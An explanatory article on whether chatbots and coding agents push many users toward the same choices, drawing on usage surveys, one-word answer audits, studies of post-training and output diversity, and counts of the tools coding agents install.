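# How language models can steer many users toward the same choices, and what evidence exists for it

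## How advice from a chatbot adds up across many people

Suppose two strangers, one in Lagos and one in Leeds, each ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a program to keep a household budget, and both get the same recommendation. The program may well be good, and a knowledgeable friend might have recommended it too. But a very large number of people now ask a small number of chatbots questions like this. If most of them get the same answer and act on it, their choices become more alike than they would otherwise have been, an effect researchers call homogenisation.

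Much of the writing on homogenisation concerns language and thought. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) reviewed work from linguistics, cognitive science and computer science, and argued that style, viewpoint and reasoning may all converge as people rely on the same models. Choices are a narrower subject and easier to count, since researchers can record which program each person installed, but it is hard to link those counts to a chatbot's advice.

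### What happens when someone asks

A language model is a program that assigns a probability, based on the text so far, to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

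How much the answers differ depends on how the probability is spread among them. Suppose one budgeting program has a 90% chance of being named. Then about ninety of every hundred people who ask will see that name, even though their conversations are separate. That program is the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Developers can also make the model favor the most likely tokens more strongly, and at the extreme everyone who types the same words gets the modal answer.

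A model trained only to predict text would be a poor adviser, since it might continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it example answers to imitate and then adjust it further with ratings or rewards. Sourati and colleagues identify both prediction and post-training as sources of sameness, because prediction favours common continuations and training on human ratings can reduce variety further.

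A recommendation is any answer in which the model names an option for the user. It may be a single pick or a list, such as five budgeting programs with a sentence on each, from which the user still has to choose. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task itself, goes further and installs the program or places the order, so the user may learn only afterwards which one it was. This difference affects uptake, the share of people who act on a recommendation they received, because people who read a list often do nothing, while an agent's choice takes effect unless the user intervenes.

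### Four conditions

Chatbot advice makes people's choices more alike only if four things hold together:

1. Many people ask.
2. They get similar answers.
3. They follow them.
4. They would have chosen more variously had they not asked.

A chatbot's advice leads many people to the same choice if many of them ask about it, the model gives them the same recommendation, and they follow it. Any one of these conditions can be missing when the others are met. A model may give the same answer every time to a question that hardly anyone asks. It may also personalise its recommendations, fitting them to what it knows about each user. If it recommends one program to a student and another to a shopkeeper, millions of people can follow its advice without making the same choice. People may also read the answer and then buy what a relative uses instead.

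The last condition, that the chatbot changes what people choose, is the easiest to overlook. If nine in ten people would have picked the market leader anyway, a chatbot that recommends it nine times in ten changes almost nothing, however uniform its answers look. Researchers can't directly observe what people who asked the chatbot would have chosen without it (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group.

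Much of the available evidence addresses only the second condition. An audit sends a model many controlled questions and counts its answers, without observing any real users. This is a good way to find out what a model recommends, but it doesn't show whether people follow the advice or what they would have chosen without it. A lopsided count also doesn't prove popularity bias, which is a tendency to recommend well-known options more often than their fit to the request warrants. The well-known program might be the right one for most people who ask.

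### Search pages and feeds

One objection is that chatbots may be no different from the shared sources people used long before them. A search for "budgeting program" also shows most people much the same few results.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, contrast language models with earlier systems for ranking places. Engineers chose the signals and objectives those systems used, and other researchers could study them. In a language model, the associations that favor one place over another emerge during training without anyone specifying them. Chen and colleagues add that people often ask when they know little about what is available, and that models then "help construct the choice set itself". Someone using a search page can click through to the eleventh result, but someone given three names by a chatbot won't see a fourth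 unless they ask.

People also seem to behave differently with a chatbot than with a search engine. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared participants who looked for information with ChatGPT and participants who used Google. In the Google group, 125 of the participants' entries mentioned weighing and filtering information, for instance by credibility or personal relevance, compared with 43 in the ChatGPT group. The researchers warn against treating these counts as measurements, and the counts are better taken as a lead for further research. The difference is plausible, though, because a page of competing links forces readers to make some comparisons that a finished answer doesn't require.

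Feed recommenders, which pick the next video or fill the "you may also like" row in an online shop, also differ from chatbots in other ways. They make suggestions without being asked, and typically draw on a person's record of clicks and purchases and on what similar people chose, so two people with different histories see different things. A chatbot answers a request, often just as the user is making a decision, and if it has no memory of the user, it has only the typed words to go on. Two people with different tastes who type the same sentence then get answers drawn from the same set of probabilities. This is less true when the chatbot has memory. One ChatGPT participant in *Learning by Chatting?* described getting a personalised guide because the system had saved information from the day before.

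Recommender feeds can also narrow choices. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles on recommenders in social media, online retail, mapping services and generative AI. One outcome it tracks is concentration, the degree to which a few options account for most choices. The survey treats congestion in cities as an extreme case. It records concentration as an outcome in the first three areas but not in generative AI, which suggests that research on concentration from generative AI was still young in 2024.

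None of this settles whether chatbots make people's choices more alike or more varied. Someone with irregular income in two currencies can explain this to a chatbot in a few sentences, and may be recommended a program that no bestseller list would have shown them. Chatbots could therefore make choices more varied, if users describe their circumstances and the model responds to what they write.

### The arithmetic

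A single line of arithmetic connects the four conditions. Let *a* be the fraction of all choosers who ask the model and follow its answer. For any one option,

**new share = (1 − *a*) × old share + *a* × the model's recommendation share**

Here *a* is the fraction of people who both ask the model and follow its recommendation. If 40% of people ask and half of those follow, *a* is 0.2. The recommendation share is the fraction of the model's recommendations that go to the option, so it reflects how similar the model's answers are. The old share serves as an estimate of the share that would have chosen the option without the model.

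In an invented market, ten budgeting programs each hold 10%. The model recommends one of them 90% of the time and the other nine equally often in the rest of its answers. If *a* is 0.2, the favoured program gets 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the market from people who did not ask or did not follow the advice, and 0.2 × 90% = 18% from those who did. Its share rises to 26%, while each rival's falls to about 8.2%.

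To turn ten shares into one figure for concentration, economists and ecologists often use the effective number of options, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equal shares give 1 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 10. After the change, the favoured program contributes 0.26² = 0.0676 to the sum and the nine others together about 0.0608, and one divided by 0.1284 is about 7.8. All ten programs are still on sale, but the market is as concentrated as one with 7.8 equally popular programs. The same calculation for other values of *a* looks like this:

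| Fraction who ask and follow (*a*) | Favoured program | Each of the other nine | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 9.6% | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 8.2% | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.1% | 1.2 |

As *a* increases, the favoured program's share rises linearly, while the effective number hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. At *a* = 0.05, the favoured program has 40% more users than before, but the market as a whole looks almost unchanged. A researcher who looked only at overall concentration might miss an increase that the program's makers would certainly notice.

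Subtracting the old share from both sides gives the change in an option's share as *a* × (recommendation share − old share). When the two shares are equal, the option's share stays the same, as with the market leader described earlier. A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers therefore need not concentrate a market. When the model's answers are more varied than the market, advice spreads people out. Suppose one program holds 90% of the market, nine others split the rest equally, and the model names all ten equally often. With *a* at 0.2, the leader falls to 74%, and the effective number rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

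The effect is smaller when the model recommends a list. If it always names the same five of the ten programs, and followers choose evenly among them, each of the five has a recommendation share of 20%. At *a* = 0.2, those five end up with 12% each and the others with 8% each, and the effective number falls only from 10 to 9.6. But if nearly all followers take the top name, the list works like a single pick.

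The formula assumes that the people who follow the model would otherwise have chosen like everybody else. But the favoured program's existing users, who are 10% of the market, might all be among the followers, who are 20%. Half the followers would then have picked the program without any advice, and its share would rise to 18% rather than 26%, even though the model's answers and the value of *a* are the same. Any study that compares people who use chatbots with people who don't has to account for the possibility that the two groups would have chosen differently anyway.

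The formula also counts only the direct effect of the advice. People who follow the advice tell their friends about the program or write about it online, and later models learn from what they wrote. Sourati and colleagues describe this kind of loop for language, in which people pick up a model's language patterns and spread them through their own writing. If something similar happens with products, the formula's figure is too low.

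### Distinctiveness and range

So far, "more alike" has meant that many people pick the same thing. This is different from each person's own choices becoming narrower, and one can increase while the other decreases.

Suppose Ana reads four crime novels a year and Ben reads four histories. Both ask the same chatbot what to read next year, and both follow the same list it gives them: a crime novel, a history, a memoir and a science fiction novel. Each reader's range, meaning how varied their own choices are, has grown from one genre to four, so both would be right to say that the chatbot broadened their reading. But their distinctiveness, meaning how far their choices differ from other people's, has fallen to nothing, because they now read the same four books.

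The example also shows that whether variety rises or falls can depend on what one counts. The pair went from two equally popular genres to four, which doubled variety by genre, but from eight different books to four, which halved variety by title. Both counts are correct. A publisher deciding which kinds of book to commission may care about genres, and an author whose book dropped off everyone's list will care about titles.

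The opposite can also happen. Two people with mixed tastes might use a feed that gradually gives one of them only crime and the other only history, so that range falls and distinctiveness rises. Pappalardo and colleagues make a related distinction between individual diversity, the variety in what one user does or consumes, and systemic diversity, the variety in the aggregate. They built their classification partly because the field used its terms so loosely that studies were hard to compare. A reported rise in diversity is of little use unless the study specifies whether it measured individual users or the aggregate.

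### How many people ask for advice

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. They ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million conversations. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. About 49% of messages were "Asking", 40% were "Doing" (requests to draft, plan or program something) and 11% were "Expressing" (personal reflection and play).

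The 49% covers "asking" messages, which OpenAI (2026) defines as those whose sender wants facts or guidance, whether to know more or to decide better. This includes a question about the boiling point of ethanol as well as one about which laptop to buy. "Doing" messages can also contain hidden choices, since someone who asks for a finished website also gets whatever software the model built it with. The share of messages that seek a recommendation could be well below 49%, but we can't calculate it from these categories.

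The number of users has kept growing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put it at more than a billion. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses, and asking remained the largest category outside work. In November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reported an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that the number had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months, and that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries was roughly a fifth of Google's. The query figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted.

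Surveys approach the question from the users' side. For the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. The shares below are of all adults, including those who never touch a chatbot:

| Use of chatbots | Share of US adults |
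|---|---|
| To search for information | 42% |
| For medical advice | 20% |
| For diet and fitness information | 20% |
| For news | 13% |
| For emotional support or advice | 10% |

Chatbot use was concentrated in a few products. About 44% of adults used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. In addition, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, so many people who never open a chatbot are probably still getting answers written by a model.

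The 42% who search for information with a chatbot are a rough upper limit on the share who would ask about a given choice, at least for chatbots proper and for American adults in early 2026. For *a* to reach the 0.2 of the worked example, all of them would have to ask about it and nearly half would have to follow the advice. So 0.2 seems too high at present for most everyday choices across a whole population, but it could easily be too low for a narrower group that consults models all day, such as programmers.

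Evidence from outside rich countries is thinner. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their full histories. Personal matters made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and the share that sought information declined only modestly over three years. Topics varied by country, with health prominent in India and Brazil, current affairs in Nigeria, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants did paid micro-work online and were mostly young, so they aren't representative of their countries. Still, their histories suggest that seeking advice from chatbots isn't limited to American office workers.

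Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the closest count of advice in a strict sense. It describes a sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In around 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The definition excludes general questions of fact and opinion, and would also exclude a programmer's question about which database to use at work, so 6% understates the share of conversations in which users seek a recommendation of any kind.

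Anthropic also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that people were very likely to adopt a model's guidance whether the stakes were high or low. In 22% of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's own data, people mentioned having also turned to another source, such as family, a professional or a website. But the transcripts end with the chat, so Anthropic cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes to find out by interviewing users afterwards.

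## Why different users and different models get the same answer

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) audited chatbots to see whether they give different people similar answers, using questions so simple that almost no reply could be wrong.

The October 2026 version of the census covers 105 models from more than twenty developers. It uses 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Name a cheese", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Parikh sent each prompt to nearly every model eight times, each time in a new conversation, and requested an ordinary amount of randomness. This produced 78,348 usable answers. Software then converted them to lower case, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches.

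There are hundreds of familiar trees, but 95% of the answers were "oak". Other prompts gave these results:

| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

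In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total. In the median category the leading answer took 58%.

"Pick a word" is the oddest case, since the models could have chosen any English word. Their 816 answers included 122 different words, but 372 were "serendipity". The next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times.

If two people each ask a model picked at random from these 105 to name a tree, both will get "oak" about 90% of the time. If they ask for any word, both will get "serendipity" about 20% of the time.

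"Serendipity" made up 49% of the answers from the major developers' 87 models, compared with 28% from the other 18, which were mostly small or tuned to play characters. Weak or obscure models therefore don't explain the agreement.

### Measuring how unusual a model's answers are

To compare models, Parikh gave each answer a surprisal score, which is higher the less often other models gave the same answer:

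**surprisal = −log₂ [ (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*) ]**

Here *n* is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers from the other models, and *V* is the number of different answers to the prompt. Adding 1 to *n* keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

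Suppose a hypothetical model answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" seven times and once with a word that no other model used. The other models gave 816 − 8 = 808 answers, of which 372 − 7 = 365 were "serendipity". Each "serendipity" scores −log₂(366 / 930), or about 1.35 bits, and the unique word scores −log₂(1 / 930), or about 9.86 bits. The average over the eight answers is about 2.4 bits, so a single rare answer raises the score considerably.

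Across all the prompts, scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The 53 models from leading US developers averaged 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese developers averaged 1.59, so country of origin made almost no difference. Models tuned to play characters averaged 2.50 bits.

A high score can come about in two ways, and they affect users differently. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, where most models named cheddar. Its users would agree with one another but differ from users of other chatbots. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scored 3.04 mostly because its answers varied from one run to the next. When Parikh set the randomness to zero, so that the model gave only its most likely answer, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all. Its favourite answers were the common ones, and ordinary sampling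 had hidden this. (Only 58 of the 105 services obeyed the zero setting, so this check doesn't work for every model.)

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the next one. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". Of the inventor answers other than "Edison", 95% were "Tesla", and of the fruit answers other than "apple", 77% were "mango". Switching to a chatbot with less typical answers may therefore just move a user from the most popular option to the second most popular.

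### People asked the same kind of question

People also give typical examples, and many would say "oak" too. For comparison, Parikh used a published study from around 2004 in which US undergraduates listed members of various categories. Twenty of its categories matched categories in the census, and Parikh took the first item each student wrote in each.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the models' trees but only 31% of the students'. The models also rarely gave some common human answers. For example, 14% of students named "orange" as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange".

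One exception was countries, where 66% of students named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. People from the same country can agree because they all name their home country, which a model doesn't have.

These figures count eight answers from each model but only one from each student. Parikh therefore also compared the two groups using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full data on the students. The effective number of answers was still lower for the models (2.2) than for the students (8.9).

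The tasks differed, since the students listed as many items as they could and the models named one. The students were also a narrow group, and a more varied set of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The comparison is good evidence that the models agree more than people do on questions like these. The size of the difference depends on the categories, though, and the ones shared with the student study have strong favourites.

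### Common words

Word frequency in written text mostly fails to explain why models give the same answer. Parikh compared the models' answers with a database of word frequencies and found that the top answer was the most common word among those given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the vegetable answers were "carrot" and only 4 of 828 were "potato". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in word frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

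Parikh also calculated how often a program would give the models' favourite answer if it drew from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is. The average was 12%, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time.

Within a category, models tended to choose more common words more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But word frequency doesn't explain why models choose one answer so much more often than the rest.

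The test counts how often a word appears anywhere, so it doesn't measure how often writers use the word as an example of its category. "Oak" could be the standard example of a tree in the training text without being an especially common word. Nobody has ruled out this explanation, which would fit the results for trees and tools better than the result for "serendipity".

In fiction, too, models often produce things that are uncommon in their training data. When given little direction, leading models often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) searched the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, an openly published model, for eleven unusual words typical of these stories. Only about 3,053 of them, or 3.8%, contained at least one of the words.

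### Training after the base model

Most developers keep their training private, but a few publish copies of a model saved at each stage. The first copy is the base model, saved before post-training. Later copies are saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then in many models after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally after reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

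Parikh put the 96 prompts to such copies and scored them against the 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning made by far the largest difference:

| Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Share matching the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% |
| After preference training | 2.18 | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% |

The largest shift toward the shared answers also came during fine-tuning in the two other model series with published intermediate stages. In one of them, Tülu 3, the later stages moved the model slightly away from the shared answers.

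Part of the jump could come from a base model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities each base model assigned to the leading answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened preferences the base model already had, such as the one for "oak".

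An experiment on metaphors supports the same conclusion. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples. These included metaphors to teach the format, but none were about time or used a river. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still tended to compare it to a river. After the researchers added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not use that comparison, and 48% of its metaphors still used a river. The model began using an implausible comparison only after training on five to seven copies of it, but a single copy was enough to strengthen a comparison it already favoured.

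Fortier and colleagues also produced the effect without any fine-tuning. When they began the text with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Two other base models favoured comparing time to a thief. The experiments cover only five topics and small models, but they suggest that imitating an assistant is enough to bring out favourites that the model learned earlier.

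"Serendipity" fits this account less well. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word". After fine-tuning, it was the top answer at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, a made-up tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". A handful of machine-written examples may have been enough to make the model favor the word, although Parikh hasn't tested this by removing them and training again.

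Which training stage reduces variety most also depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, measuring how much repeated answers differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on answers from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety. After the developers fine-tuned a copy of that model again on material from more sources, its variety was 38% below the base model's. Preference training then reduced the copy's variety by another 23 percentage points.

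Human taste may contribute at that later stage. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research that traced part of the narrowing to raters who favour familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which variety fell during preference training but not during fine-tuning. This conflicts with Parikh's result, but Liu measured something different, and the models' training data may also have differed.

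Developers have a reason to accept this loss of variety, because each user can get a better response even as different users' responses become more alike. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that both finished versions had lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet an automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Longer answers

One-word answers are easy to match, but most people want longer ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as those for slogans, stories and ideas. The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, repeating each request 50 times per model.

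They compared the replies using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 replies to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

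Some replies matched word for word. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, both opened a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the metaphors formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The researchers did not establish what caused the similarity.

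A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of replies to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay on oxygen. In a later version of their paper, they call the random pairs "not a matched baseline".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data. They measured the similarity between pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label each reply's main idea. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two replies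 can therefore count as near-duplicates under the original threshold even though a reader would say they express different ideas.

The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implied. In the data from *Artificial Hivemind*, about 61% of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The time metaphors were also concentrated, though not in the way Jiang and colleagues had described. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original replies by their metaphor for time. A river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. In 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 81%. There was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no real second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

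The researchers couldn't say whether people would give more varied answers, because writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human metaphors from paid online workers, but dropped the results because they suspected that most had come from language models. Parikh's comparison with students provides some of the missing human data. Exact matching avoids the threshold problem, but only for single words.

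### The breadth of what models tell people

For someone who wants information, the range of facts and arguments they see matters more than variety of wording. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that range for 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They used 200 differently worded prompts per topic, split the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure is related to the effective number of options but gives more weight to rare claims.

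Every model produced a narrower range of claims than a Google search. The search results, at most 40 pages per topic, averaged an effective 3,110 different claims. GPT-5 came closest, with 2,621. Wright and colleagues think their adjustment for sample size understates the gap.

The comparison is between two pools of information that many people draw from, since hardly anyone reads forty pages about the Berlin Wall or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. It shows that chatbot users as a group would probably encounter fewer different claims than a group that reads widely across the search results. If most searchers read only the top page, this difference could shrink or disappear.

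Models covered considerably more when they were given web pages to draw on while answering, which added about 657 to an average of 940. Smaller models covered more than larger ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' English-language claims often matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one, and the local-language one was never the better match by a clear margin. People who ask about their own country's history may therefore get an outsider's account of it.

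### Changes across releases

Whether newer models are more alike depends on what researchers measure. Wright and colleagues found that newer releases made more varied claims in most of the model families they tested. The exception was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found the opposite trend between companies. They compared 68 models released from March 2023 to July 2026, using embeddings and one reply per prompt. In a test that asks for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance between replies from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both results could be true, since each model's replies might become more varied while different companies' models came to produce a similar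 range of replies. But embeddings also reflect style and format, so some of the decline may come from companies' models laying out answers in the same way.

Parikh's exact matching avoids that problem and shows no general trend. Among the six largest model families, newer releases tended to give more common answers, but once Parikh separated small models from large ones, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more typical over time. Claude's did too until Opus 4.5, the most typical of all the models. Several later Claude releases moved away from typical answers, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98 bits, though Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35.

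Developers' choices can shift the score a lot. Two DeepSeek models that share a base model scored 1.61 and 3.23. Default settings matter too. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without first reasoning in writing, and 22 of them gave more typical answers with reasoning on.

### From one word to advice

The one-word rule doesn't create the agreement. Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer each reply settled on. "Oak" still led 95% of the time, while "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. The rule made more difference for names. When asked for a painter in one word, most models answered "Picasso", but in free replies the most common choice was Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of models also changed noticeably, so a model's score in the census is only a rough guide to how typical its longer answers will be.

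Real requests for advice usually include details, such as a small, shady garden, which may make the answers more varied. But details can also lead everyone to a new shared answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The census can't show which effect is stronger in practice, because every model received the same wording, with no information about the person asking.

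"Birch" is as good an answer as "oak" when a model is asked to name a tree, so the 95% share for "oak" can't reflect its merits. When models agree on software, such as the tools that coding assistants pick, the agreement might reflect the software's merits.

Parikh asked for only one item at a time, but chatbots often give advice as a list. If "mustard" nearly always comes after "ketchup", two users' lists of three condiments may overlap heavily. The census also gives each of its 105 models equal weight, although most people use only a few chatbots. Those chatbots often have web search or memory, which Parikh's tests left out. All the prompts were in English, so it is still unknown whether a user who writes in Yoruba or Hindi would also get "oak" as an answer.

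## The tools that coding assistants choose

A coding assistant asked for a database may choose one and add it to the project within minutes, whereas a person who asks a chatbot to name a tree can ignore the answer. Software choices are also easier to study than most, because programs list the outside code they rely on and many of those lists are public.

### From a request to an installed package

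Programmers usually rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A library is a package of ready-made functions, while a framework is a larger package that shapes the whole program. A project's dependencies are the packages it needs, and a file in the project lists their names.

Suppose a developer types "add a database" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads the files to see which language and packages the project already uses. The model then picks a database, say PostgreSQL, and a library to connect to it, say Drizzle, by generating their names as it would any other text. The agent runs a command that downloads Drizzle and adds it to the project's list of dependencies, then writes the code that uses it and saves the changes in the project's history. Colleagues who later download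 the project and install its dependencies get Drizzle too, even if they have never used an agent.

A coding assistant installs the tool it chooses, so the developer adopts that tool unless they name another product in the request, refuse the install command or undo the change.

### Popular libraries, and Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested which tools models choose when nobody specifies one. The eight models, which are now old, included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each answered 525 small Python tasks three times, and none of the tasks named a library.

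All eight models most often used NumPy for arithmetic on large sets of numbers, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the reference solution did not. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a task often has more than one good solution. The prompt also instructed the models to use an outside library, which may have encouraged needless ones, but their preferences changed little when the researchers loosened that instruction.

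Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, but the reference solutions to the same tasks used 34, so the small number may come from the tasks. Twist and colleagues see it as a lack of diversity, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

Their open-ended projects are better evidence. The researchers asked each model 100 times to "write the initial code" for each of five kinds of project. For a program that collects data from web pages, all eight models used the same two libraries, Requests and Beautiful Soup, in every attempt. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, which dates from 2010. FastAPI, a newer framework that was gaining users faster, appeared in 9%.

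Models showed the same pattern when choosing programming languages. Twist and colleagues tested eight models on five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react with very little delay. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most common in eight. No model ever used Rust, which people often choose for speed and memory safety. Some of the projects are debatable, since plenty of people write desktop programs in Python, but the trading platform is a fair test, and several models wrote it in Python every time.

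When the researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for these projects, the models seldom put Python near the top. The language a model ranked first matched the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Auditing a chatbot's advice is therefore not a substitute for auditing what an agent installs.

### What Claude Code installs

For newer models, the most detailed counts come from Amplifying, a company that tests coding agents. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) set up four small starter projects: a web application for managing projects, a Python data service, a browser-based invoicing application and a command-line tool. They gave Claude Code requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?" The requests covered 20 categories of tool, with five wordings for each. The researchers ran every request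 that suited a given project three times on each of three Claude models, and reset the project before each run.

This gave 2,430 responses in February 2026. Claude itself then read them and identified the main tool in 2,073 of them.

| What the project needed | Most common pick | Share of identifiable picks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% (152 of 162) |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% (64 of 70) |
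| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% (64 of 71) |
| Styling | Tailwind CSS | 68% (52 of 76) |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 58% (73 of 125) |
| User login | the agent's own code | 48% (52 of 109) |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis | 42% (32 of 77) |
| Live updates | the agent's own code | 21% (15 of 72) |

For automated testing and release, the effective number of options was only about 1.1. The percentages exclude responses without a clear pick, which matters for some rows. For example, Claude Code picked Stripe in 64 of 90 responses (71%). Across all categories, it asked a clarifying question in 136 responses and requested permission in another 68, and a real developer could have steered it at those points.

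The agent's own code was the most common choice, with 252 of the 2,073 picks. It appeared in 12 of the 20 categories but led in only three: user login, live updates and feature flags (switches that turn part of a program on for some users). When agents write separate login systems for two developers, the systems may well share the same weaknesses even though the developers have no product in common.

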